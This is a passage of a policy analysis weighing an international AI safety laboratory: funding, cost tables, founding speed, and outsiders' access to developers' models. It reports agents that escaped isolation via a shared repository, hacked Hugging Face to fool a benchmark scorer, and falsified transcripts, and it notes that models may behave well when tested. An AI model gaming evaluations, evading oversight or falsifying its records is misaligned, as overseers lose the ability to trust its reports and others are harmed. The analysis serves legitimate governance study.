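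Safety research would fit best in the second part of RAISE, "Science for AI", which covers research on AI itself. The call for this part, CORDIS's *Apply AI*, asks leading institutes to form a distributed "European AI Institute", draw up a five-year agenda and push "the frontier of the domain". The call does not mention safety. The institutes could work on interpretability or reliability, and some probably will, but the call does not require it. RAISE has no fixed share for safety, so the share will depend on which projects the Commission selects. By the definition used here, RAISE is a European research programme and not yet an international AI safety research project.

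RAISE was still in its pilot phase at the end of August 2026, when the Commission was recruiting scientists for an advisory board, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Call for experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board is closing soon* (2026). The board will help steer fundamental AI research and AI in science, so its members could ask for more work on safety before the programme expands.

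In October the Commission began collecting pledges of models, computing power and training from companies and foundations. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* lists Nvidia, Mistral and Google DeepMind among the first contributors. CERN joined through a partnership with the French company Mistral, and the two plan to train a model on simulated particle collisions. Marchandon reports in *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare, a new AI model* that it could replace several of the specialised programs physicists use to identify particles.

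Google's pledge to European researchers falls far short of the access a safety laboratory would need. The company offered up to 200 researchers a total of $3 million in computing credits, or about $15,000 each if 200 share it equally, according to Qubit's *A Google európai kutatóknak is elérhetővé teszi a legfejlettebb tudományos AI-modelljeit* (2026). They could also use five scientific tools, including a weather model and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Only one of the five, a system for discovering algorithms, is built on Gemini, Google's general-purpose model. Researchers could use that system to solve problems in mathematics or computing, but the offer does not include Gemini's weights or a version without safeguards.

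## Does safety research gain from being pooled in one laboratory?

CFG wanted most of its researchers in one European hub, while the Commission left them at their own institutions and linked them through RAISE. To choose between arrangements like these, a government has to know what it hopes to gain by pooling safety research at all. The case for a single international laboratory rests on five premises:

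1. Safety research is a public good, so companies and individual states spend too little on it.
2. It has large fixed costs that states can meet only by sharing them.
3. Researchers at one site coordinate better than researchers at many.
4. States can found the laboratory quickly enough for its results to matter.
5. Lack of knowledge is the main obstacle to safe AI.

A government could accept some of these without wanting the laboratory. For example, if it believed only that safety research was short of money, it could give grants to existing groups.

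### Is safety research short of money?

Companies have the same reason as governments to let others pay for safety research, since they can use whatever their competitors publish. Gan (2026) also notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that a chip running a safety experiment cannot serve customers or help train a stronger model at the same time. So a company has good reasons to do less of this research than would be best for everyone.

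It is harder to show how large the shortage is, because there seems to be no public total for what governments or companies spend. Charitable money is easier to follow. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists thirteen funders, whose giving adds up to about $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. These totals are rough because some money is counted twice, when one funder gives to another, and because the largest entry for 2026, $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, is for catastrophic risks generally. Some of the money also pays for training and policy work. Still, charitable funding has grown very quickly. It also depends on a few donors, and the *Bulletin* noted in July that the big ones, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had been in the field for a long time.

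The available figures for how much companies devote to safety research are mostly targets. OpenAI promised in 2023 to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI. Bengio and others asked for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety, as did the IDAIS scientists. Gan's figure of 5 per cent of computing power is a modelling assumption. The leading developers and several charities set up an AI Safety Fund in late 2023. It had a little over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, and one of its rounds drew more than 100 proposals.

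One objection to the premise is that customers will pay for safety. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) calls reliable AI an unmet market need, because high-value industries want confidence in a system before they use it widely. This is probably right about faults that customers notice. A bank will pay for a chatbot that never misquotes an interest rate, but it has much less reason to pay extra for a model that is less likely to help a stranger make a weapon. The premise therefore holds up best for research on rare and catastrophic harms.

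Governments could also make companies do the research themselves. Gan models a regulator that moves a developer's computing power into safety work during an 18-month period, in which AI advances from automating programming to surpassing the best human experts. At first the developer uses 50 per cent of its computing power to build stronger models, 45 per cent to serve customers and 5 per cent for safety. The regulator then shifts some of the customers' share to safety, so that customers lose about two months' service, and concentrates the extra safety work early in the period. In the model this cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent with a lower starting risk. The starting risks come from a scenario, so the results only illustrate how such a rule might work.

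A rule like this would need no joint laboratory, and the research would happen where the models are. But safety research is difficult to distinguish from capabilities research, as Gan acknowledges, and a company could relabel ordinary product work to meet its quota. Governments could more easily check how a public laboratory spent its money.

### What corresponds to a particle collider

A collider produces nothing until it is complete. *Building Big Science from the Bottom Up*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, points out that joint projects on this scale take a tremendous amount of coordination, diplomacy and public relations. CERN's collider was expensive enough to justify that effort.

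A research group can use ten AI chips or ten thousand, and can rent them by the hour. The Centre for Future Generations' *EU needs a CERN moment* argues that "bigger is better" in AI investment and that the best chips cost too much for any single European company or country. That argument is about building a world-class developer, but many evaluations and interpretability studies need far fewer chips.

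Controlled experiments on large models may be the closest equivalent in safety research to a particle collider. To test whether models learn to hide their mistakes when training rewards finished tasks too early, researchers could train ten large models that differ only in when those rewards begin, then compare how often each one hides a mistake. A company has little commercial reason to train ten nearly identical models, and a university could not afford to train even one. If the effect appeared only in large models, an experiment on smaller models would miss it. A highly secure building for studying dangerous models would be another large fixed cost.

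However, states would not have to share costs on this scale. Coefficient Giving alone expects to allocate $1 billion in 2026, which is about 0.02 per cent of Germany's yearly economic output. Pooling becomes necessary for the much larger European proposal. Smaller countries have a better argument for pooling. According to Science Business, CERN's founders knew no single European nation could rival American and Soviet science. AI has a similar imbalance, since the United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

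There is also a case for spending very little. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026) proposes an institution of about fourteen resident scholars, costing $12 million a year, and contrasts it with plans for a CERN for AI that would cost billions. The proposal is modeled on nuclear strategy research at the RAND Corporation, whose researchers and associates took about fifteen years to develop ideas such as deterrence and second-strike capability. Fourteen scholars might develop comparable ideas for AI governance. They could not find out why a particular model deceives its users, but a larger laboratory could spend a great deal on experiments before anyone had the right idea.

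### What $1 billion a year would buy

The table shows what the G7 countries, South Korea, Australia and Singapore would each pay if they founded a laboratory with a budget of $1 billion a year. Shares are based on gross domestic product in 2025, in round figures, used here in place of CERN's measure of national income. CERN's convention allows its Council to limit any one member's share, so the last column applies a 25 per cent limit.

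| Member | By national income | With a 25 per cent limit |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $543 million | $250 million |
| Germany | $89 million | $145 million |
| Japan | $76 million | $125 million |
| United Kingdom | $71 million | $116 million |
| France | $60 million | $99 million |
| Italy | $44 million | $73 million |
| Canada | $41 million | $67 million |
| South Korea | $34 million | $55 million |
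| Australia | $32 million | $52 million |
| Singapore | $11 million | $17 million |

Without a limit on its share, the United States would pay more than half the laboratory's costs, and the laboratory could close if it withdrew. The United States might also object to having only one vote, the same as Singapore. If it never joined, Germany's share would rise to about $194 million and Singapore's to $23 million, which both could still afford.

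The laboratory might spend $500 million of its budget on computing power, $350 million on staff, and the rest on offices, security and administration. Pataki and colleagues estimated that 200,000 Nvidia GB200 units, with their connections and buildings, would cost €24.5 billion, or about €122,500 each. Spread over a four-year life, with electricity added, this is roughly $37,000 per unit per year, so the laboratory could run about 13,500 units, with two chips each. Buying them all at the start would cost about $1.9 billion, so it would have to rent, borrow or build up its stock gradually. These estimates use 2024 prices, and a shortage or a new generation of chips could change them considerably.

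Each chip can do about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second. If the laboratory's programs reached 40 per cent of that speed, 27,000 chips would do 2.7 × 10^19 operations a second. A training run the size of GPT-4's, at around 2 × 10^25 operations, would then take about nine days, and the experiment with ten models would take about three months. But the laboratory would have only about 7 per cent as many chips as the European one, so it could not expect to train models like those of the leading companies.

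Pay is the other large cost. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, recent PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the US government's usual pay cap of just under $200,000, and senior researchers earn five times the cap or more. Matching these salaries would mean paying about $400,000 and $1 million. For $350 million, the laboratory could employ 100 senior researchers, 500 recent PhDs, and 200 engineers and support staff at $250,000 each. An organisation founded by treaty can set its own pay, which avoids one problem the Federation sees in US government hiring, but it could not offer shares in a fast-growing company.

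These 800 people would be a large group for AI safety, but the budget would be small next to commercial spending on AI. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion that year, largely in data centres.

| Spending | Approximate amount per year | Multiple of the laboratory's budget |
|---|---|---|
| Thirteen charitable funders, expected for 2026 | $1.85 billion | 1.9 |
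| CERN members' contributions | $1.5 billion (1.2 billion Swiss francs) | 1.5 |
| The European laboratory proposed by CFG | $12 billion (€10.5 billion) | 12 |
| The four companies' planned investment in 2026 | $725 billion | 725 |

The four companies would spend the laboratory's annual budget in about twelve hours. A laboratory that only studied AI would not need to match their spending, because one finding can apply to every model that uses the same training method. The smaller budget would be a much bigger problem for a laboratory that tried to build competing models.

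### A business test of the laboratory's value

RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) suggests a way to judge whether an affordable laboratory would also add much to what others do. It reviews CERN's history and identifies five concepts of a CERN for AI among other scholars' overlapping and competing descriptions. It proposes assessing each concept with Porter's five forces, a business strategy tool that Michael Porter of Harvard Business School developed in the 1970s to explain why some industries are more profitable than others. The forces are rivalry among existing competitors, the threat of new ones, the availability of substitutes, and the bargaining power of suppliers and of buyers. RAND expects the method to help show which concept might deliver the greatest value, and what coordination and implementation problems states would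 have to overcome.

Porter's method gives mixed results for the $1 billion laboratory. Its suppliers would be powerful, since a few companies design most advanced AI chips and a few others own the models that researchers most want to study. Its "buyers", the developers and regulators who use its findings, could ignore them without penalty. Company safety teams, national institutes and grant-funded groups already offer substitutes. New competitors could enter easily with a good idea and some rented chips, and rivals would compete mostly for staff.

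These would be reasons for a business to stay out, but a public laboratory does not need a profit, and its members would benefit even if someone else solved a safety problem first. They should worry more about the developers that supply the laboratory. Pooling might give members more leverage, whatever its effect on cost, because a developer can refuse one small country more easily than ten that regulate many of its customers.

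### One site or many

Researchers in the same building can ask each other why an experiment failed, which published papers often leave out. They can also share expensive equipment, and a single laboratory is easier to secure than a network of universities. Some of these benefits do not require a single site. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) lists ways for companies to coordinate while remaining separate, such as telling each other about accidents and near misses, sharing evaluation methods, or pooling computing power for safety tests. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tried one form of cooperation by testing each other's models.

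States can also pool money without moving researchers. The UK AI Security Institute leads the Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million whose backers include charities, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, according to Manifund. Canada contributed $1 million through the research organisation CIFAR, which supports four Canadian projects with up to $165,000 a year each (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). This approach is quick and keeps researchers at their own institutions, but a grant of that size would not cover one recent graduate's pay at a frontier developer, let alone a large training run.

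The main drawback of a single site is the loss of independent approaches. Suppose ten groups each pursue a different idea with one chance in ten of success. If their failures are unrelated, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent. Now suppose they all work for a director who favours projects based on the same assumption, which has an even chance of being right. Each idea has one chance in five if the assumption is right and none if it is wrong. The average chance per idea is still one in ten and the groups cost the same, but the chance of at least one success falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.8^10), or about 45 per cent.

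A single laboratory can reduce this loss if its rules protect disagreement. At CERN, separate teams designed and run the two large general-purpose detectors, ATLAS and CMS. Both teams announced evidence for the Higgs boson in 2012, and physicists trusted the result more because each team had checked the other. Many of these physicists worked at their home universities. A safety laboratory could copy this by giving rival teams separate budgets and letting outside groups use its chips. The large training experiments and the secure building justify some concentration, but most of the rest of the research could happen elsewhere.

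### Could the laboratory open in time?

CERN's founders moved quickly by diplomatic standards. Louis de Broglie proposed a multinational laboratory in December 1949, and five months later the American physicist Isidor Rabi got UNESCO involved. Eleven countries signed a first agreement 21 months after that. According to Seifert, the countries settled the financing and the convention about three and a half years after de Broglie's proposal, but still had to ratify the convention. CERN's first accelerator started operating in 1957. By contrast, ITER's members took more than twenty years after the Geneva summit to sign an agreement.

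AI capabilities are growing quickly relative to the time it takes to set up an institution. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, estimated in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that the length of tasks the best models can complete with 50% success had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates are closer to four months. Even at that slower rate, models would handle tasks nearly six times as long after ten months, the time the EU took to set up EuroHPC. CFG's target year of 2026 has already arrived, and nobody has founded the laboratory.

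A delay also makes the research less valuable in Gan's model, because safety knowledge reduces every later risk and so protects less if it arrives late. If states first proposed a laboratory at the start of his 18-month period and took as long to found it as CERN took, it would open more than three years after the period ended. It would also start with less computing power relative to the companies. Gan assumes that a developer's computing power doubles every six months, so a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would fall to an eighth of its original size relative to the developer in 18 months.

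The politics may also be harder now. An article in CERN Courier, the laboratory's own magazine, points out that CERN's founders were mostly Western Europeans from one scientific discipline, and that they included Nobel laureates who could win over diplomats. A new global institution would have to unite more varied countries, overcome technological nationalism and avoid capture by multinational companies. The article still calls for more organisations like CERN.

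States could start work before they finished the treaty. CERN's founders signed their first agreement about 26 months after de Broglie's speech and looked for a site while they were still writing the convention. An AI laboratory could begin even sooner, with rented chips and staff on loan from national institutes, and grants could start within months. The premise is therefore reasonable for a small project among willing states. For a new treaty organisation with a large data centre, it is reasonable only if AI advances much more slowly than it has since 2024.

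### Whether research or enforcement should come first

The 2026 LessWrong post that favours red lines and inspections rejects the fifth premise, arguing that enforcement and political will are scarcer than knowledge. It cites the commitments that AI companies made in Seoul in 2024 to define when a model's risks would become intolerable. Each company chose its own limits, and the post calls OpenAI's limit on self-improving AI inadequate. A better safety method would not fix this if companies could still choose a weak limit.

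The post argues that states will not trust each other enough to respect red lines without independent verification of the kind the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons provides for the chemical weapons treaty. As evidence of political support for this approach, it notes that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called for international oversight at the India AI Impact Summit. The post expects that a politically realistic CERN for AI would be a laboratory trying to catch up with the companies, which would do little for safety. It argues that a pause combined with a merger of the leading companies would help more, but does not expect this to happen.

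Recent events give the objection some support. If Yann LeCun is right that the AI incidents of 2026 were mainly engineering failures, the companies involved needed to apply existing security practices more carefully, and an inspector could have made them do so. A company that neglects the methods it already has might also neglect new ones from an international laboratory.

But how soon inspectors could start work depends on the rule they enforce. Nuclear inspectors weigh and sample material, compare it with a country's records, and seal containers. AI inspectors could do something similar with chips, so they could begin enforcing a limit on computing power with fairly simple tools. Enforcing a red line against deceiving human supervisors would depend on unfinished research, because a model might behave well whenever it detects a test. The objection is therefore convincing for limits on equipment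 but much weaker for rules about what models may do.

An inspectorate might be no faster to set up than a research laboratory. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in December 1953, and the IAEA was founded in 1957. Its inspectors gained broad powers over nuclear material in states without nuclear weapons only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. An inspectorate also has to include the states whose companies it would inspect, while a laboratory could start with a few countries that already agree.

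## Can a laboratory outside the companies do the research?

A few willing states could found a safety laboratory, but most of them have no frontier developer on their territory and could not order one to hand over a model. The laboratory would have to obtain models by voluntary agreement, use a regulator's legal access, share staff with the companies, or work only on open-weight models. Its findings would depend on which of these it could arrange.

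### From API access to the training data

Suppose the laboratory wants to know why a model conceals its mistakes. Its researchers can use an API to set impossible tasks and count how often the model claims success. Some companies also let outsiders read a model's raw chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem. This may reveal whether the model detected its failure before claiming success. Checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training, help researchers find out when the behavior began. With the weights, they can look for the internal pattern behind the behavior and try to suppress it. To establish the cause, they may have to remove part of the training data and retrain the model, which requires the data, the company's training software and a great deal of computing power.

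| Relationship with developers | Research it permits | Research it mostly rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement | Tests of chosen models, usually for a fixed period | Work that would expose trade secrets |
| Access required by law | Tests of whether a model is dangerous or its developer obeys the law | Long studies with no regulatory purpose |
| Shared staff | Studies of training, internal use and the company's own safeguards | Studies whose evidence must all be public |
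| Open-weight models only | Interpretability research and trials of new training methods | Studies of the strongest models and of how companies use them internally |

Researchers can get the weights of open-weight models without negotiating for access. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that these models trail the best closed ones by about four months. This is a small disadvantage for slow work. By the end of a year-long interpretability study, an open model would be about 16 months behind the best closed ones, while a closed model that was the best at the start would be about 12 months behind. But models with similar abilities can have different faults because their developers trained them differently. Developers also often release the weights without the training data.

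Companies also have models that they never sell. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked companies including Hugging Face, whose website developers use to share models and data. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. Nobody could have learned about that model by studying open weights.

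Governments can compel some access. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power under the EU's AI Act to evaluate general-purpose models, either itself or through independent experts. It can request access through an API or other technical means, or request source code, and can fine a company that refuses. An international laboratory could supply some of the experts. However, the Act provides for evaluations that check compliance or investigate large-scale risks, and a five-year study of how deception develops during training would not fit either purpose well. The power may be most useful as leverage, since a company that could face a compulsory evaluation has more reason to offer access on acceptable terms.

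### What the companies promised and what they have allowed

Some developers gave outside researchers access before making any general promise to do so. Between February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators, who would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess its training processes as well as its finished models. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

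Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun work. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish.

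In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had divided the work among METR and three other groups. The others are Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers; Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that studies model behaviour; and Goodfire, an interpretability company. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of groups but thought the terms fell short of Altman's promise.

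| Evaluator and company | What it may study | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | The company's internal systems, for a broad assessment of risk | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | One run, within agreed access and resources |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control | Four months, with agreed models, claims and staff contacts |
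| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar faults | Six weeks, with nothing published about unreleased models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal computations during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI gives some outside researchers deep access in some areas. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's team of six will be able to see relevant code, datasets and records of training rewards, and to query checkpoints. But Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to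 talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

These terms are for people who check claims about particular models. An international laboratory would want to pursue its own questions for years, and the pilots don't yet show that companies would allow this. METR's access at Anthropic excludes model architecture (the design of the network), which interpretability researchers would often need to know. Goodfire's researchers will study the internals of OpenAI's models, but mostly for OpenAI's benefit, and Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work.

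The companies can also withdraw access. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal powers. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. This is a stronger objection to calling METR a regulator than to letting it do research, because a researcher can learn a good deal even from access that ends after a year. A laboratory planning a long project would still want a written guarantee of access, which several governments together might obtain.

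Public money would also make evaluators less financially dependent on the companies they assess. Anthropic will pay Accenture, a consulting company, to evaluate its work, although the two already have a joint business group. Some evaluators have argued in an open letter that nobody in this role should have other significant commercial business with the developer (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*). Non-profits such as METR and Transluce refuse payment for these assessments, so they have to find the money elsewhere. A laboratory funded by governments could send staff into a company without charging it.

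### What METR could establish about the Hugging Face attack

The investigation of the July attack is a good test of how much outsiders can learn inside a company. OpenAI had run thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which they must break into test software through a specified flaw. Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents began looking for ways to cheat. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened.

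OpenAI gave METR's investigators about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) used these to reconstruct the agents' attack almost hour by hour. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had found a way to leave each other messages in a shared software repository. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Agents had also falsified small parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, so such records are not fully reliable.

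The investigators could say much less about why the models behaved this way. OpenAI had chosen the dates and questions, and had left out earlier incidents during training. One researcher noted that agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they took orders from each other, but that question was outside the agreed scope. OpenAI redacted some details of how it had trained the main model. The investigators saw only one transcript from the ten days before OpenAI wiped the agents' first message board on 6 July, and had to accept the company's assurance that they were missing nothing critical.

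METR would want much more access for a full investigation, according to The Decoder. Investigators should be able to run all the models involved, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, they could also remove parts of the data to see how the behaviour changes. A research laboratory would need similar access to develop a remedy, and no company has yet announced that it will give outsiders all of it.

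The visit went well partly because OpenAI cooperated, twice inviting the investigators back when they pointed out gaps in the data. METR's staff acknowledged, however, that they knew their report might discourage companies from admitting outsiders after future incidents. They said this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, although they stood by their conclusions. An international laboratory that received models from several developers, or could turn to a regulator, would depend less on any one company's goodwill and so have less reason to worry about offending it.

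METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave the main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company withheld the details because they were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster (quoted in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

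Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) points out that readers therefore have to take more on trust than they should. Redactions on this scale would hurt a research laboratory more than an auditor, because other developers need to be able to repeat the laboratory's methods. McCandlish's explanation applies most to knowledge that would make models stronger, so a company should have less reason to suppress a new test for deception. The company might still object if the test revealed how its models reason.

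The premise that companies will grant enough access therefore holds for evaluating models and investigating what they did, but it is unproven for research into causes and remedies, at least on the newest models.

### Would it take researchers from where they are needed?

Ho and colleagues feared that an AI Safety Project would draw researchers away from the companies building the most advanced models, and suggested dual appointments to counter this. Chatham House added that outsiders learn about problems late, even when a company eventually publishes them, and that good researchers may avoid a public body that is always behind the companies.

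OpenAI's staff worked as closely with the models as anyone could, but that alone did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage in the company's software repository. Staff investigated, paused some evaluations and fixed the flaw that had given agents administrator access. They approved a restart on 7 July, and the next day agents were leaving each other messages again. The company might have done worse with fewer safety specialists, but the episode suggests that insiders also need the time and authority to keep experiments paused until someone understands the problem.

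How much harm recruitment would do depends on where the staff come from. The $1-billion-a-year laboratory considered above could match company pay for about 600 researchers. The number of people working specifically on AI safety is probably far higher than the estimate of fewer than 200 that Tom's Guide repeats from a film, given how much charities alone give to the field. If that estimate were right, the laboratory could not hire 600 without training hundreds of newcomers. Even in a larger field, 600 experienced people would be a large share of the total, and many would have to come from company safety teams. A smaller laboratory that recruited from universities and neighbouring fields would do much less harm.

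Companies can also draw staff away from outside laboratories. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites, and Goodfire turned it down. A company could not buy a laboratory founded by treaty, but it could hire the staff. There seems to be little direct evidence on how safety inside a company changes when safety researchers leave, so the size of the harm is a guess.

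Dual appointments would keep people near the models but make it harder for them to be independent. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess, a requirement that many of its own employees presumably would not meet. Dual appointments are therefore a poor arrangement for people judging whether their employer's model is safe. They are easier to defend for people developing safety methods, because other researchers can check whether the methods work.

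Employees who deal with outsiders may also risk their jobs. In October OpenAI dismissed three people who had worked on safety. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, and denied discouraging contact with evaluators. Either way, a dual appointment would need a contract that states what the researcher may tell each employer.

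The 2026 pilots suggest a better remedy: the laboratory could send its own employees to work inside a company for some months. They would learn how the developer trains its models and bring that experience back to the laboratory, and the developer would not lose any safety staff. The laboratory might not be able to send whomever it liked, however, because OpenAI insists on approving Transluce's staff beforehand, and its protocols cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

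### Whether companies use what outsiders find

Companies tend to act quickly when an outsider finds a specific fault that is easy to correct. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. OpenAI says it fixed them within one business day. The flaws threatened paying customers, and fixing them did not require delaying a new model.

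Outside reviews have also changed what companies write about risk. METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI systems automating research, then published an updated review that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make in the public version. OpenAI said the investigation by METR and Redwood Research had informed its own analysis of the July attack. These results are useful, but it is harder to tell whether either company trained or used its models differently afterwards.

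Advice that would slow a company down has had less success. In January 2025 METR argued that a model can be dangerous before its public release, because the developer's own staff and systems already use it. Outsiders still did much of their testing on the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument, since it offers the kind of evaluation it recommends. But the model mainly responsible for the attack was never meant for release, so a test before release would have missed it.

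METR's pilot with four companies in early 2026 was a step towards following this advice, more than a year after the warning. The larger change came only after the attack had become a public scandal. Earlier outside tests might not have prevented the attack, but the delay shows that companies can be slow to follow a sound recommendation when it takes time and requires them to give up some secrecy.

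An international laboratory should therefore expect companies to quickly adopt tests and repairs that fit into existing products. A method that doubled the cost of training would probably need help from a regulator or large customers. Sending findings to someone with power over the company might also help. Transluce's unredacted report, for instance, will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may not achieve much if they have little influence on development decisions, and the same is true of research on safety methods.

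### When AI systems do the research

AI systems can now do part of this research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a study linked to Anthropic's fellowship programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked AI agents to correct faults in a model by training it further. The agents proposed training methods and data. They had to improve the model's scores on several safety benchmarks at once without greatly reducing its general ability.

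The study covered ten faults, including deception, flattery and vulnerability to "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. The best methods significantly reduced each one. The improvement also appeared on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer test conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times as large. Starting the agents with ideas from human researchers did not improve their results.

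The main caveat, which is in the title, is that these were well-characterised failures. Public benchmarks already measured them, so the agents could tell whether they were making progress. No such benchmark exists for a fault that nobody has noticed, and a model that recognises a test may score well without having improved. Chen and colleagues therefore claim only that automating work on well-understood faults may soon be practical.

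This is partly good news for a laboratory outside the companies, which could run such agents on an open-weight model, publish the method, and let developers try it on their larger models. METR's investigators also used AI agents, to read transcripts that three people could not have read in the time available. OpenAI gave them free API credits, of which they used about $400,000 worth, a sum that a publicly funded laboratory could easily afford.

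Automating research makes access to the strongest models more valuable, because the models do the research as well as being its subject. If open-weight models trail the strongest models by four months, and the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every three to four months, a laboratory relying on open-weight models could automate tasks only 40 to 50 per cent as long. It could narrow the gap by paying for API access to the best public models. A company would still have its unreleased models, and could use them to improve its next generation before outsiders had access to them.

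This advantage already seems to be growing at Anthropic. METR estimated that by October 2026 the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). It attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to the use of AI. Both figures are very uncertain and are based largely on tasks with clear answers. According to Lorica, the acceleration falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes models from other companies. Mowshowitz adds in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could still argue that the underlying pace had hardly changed. So a laboratory without access to internal models might be late to notice that its own research was falling behind.

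The companies may also need less help with faults they can already measure, since their own agents could correct those. An outside laboratory would then contribute more by finding faults that no benchmark measures. To do that, it would need to study new models early, including in the settings where companies first use them, and developers have been slowest to grant this kind of access.

The laboratory would also have to decide which AI systems to trust with its own work. One of METR's analysis agents gave a misleading account by failing to point out that an agent involved in the attack had behaved maliciously and deceptively. A second agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have been too harsh. METR saw no evidence that either had misled it on purpose. A laboratory could have people read a sample of the transcripts. It could also compare the judgements of models from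 several developers, but it would need access to more than one company's models.

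## Which states would belong, and what governments have built so far

The choice of member states affects who pays for the laboratory, who believes its findings, and which models it can study. A company that lends its newest model to a laboratory run by the United States and Britain might refuse to lend it to one with Chinese staff. Governments could start with a small group of allies and admit others later, open the laboratory to every state, or build it around the United States and China.

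| Membership | Legitimacy | Speed | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few allies, widening later | Weak outside the group, where findings may look like one bloc's policy | Fastest, since the founders can lend staff and money from existing institutes | Strongest, with few people to vet |
| Every state | Strongest, if poorer members do real work | Slowest, because many governments must agree on the rules | Weakest for unreleased models, adequate for open-weight ones |
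| The United States and China at the centre | Strong where the two agree, weaker among states left out | Depends on relations between two governments | Poor, since each side would suspect the other's staff |

### A few allies

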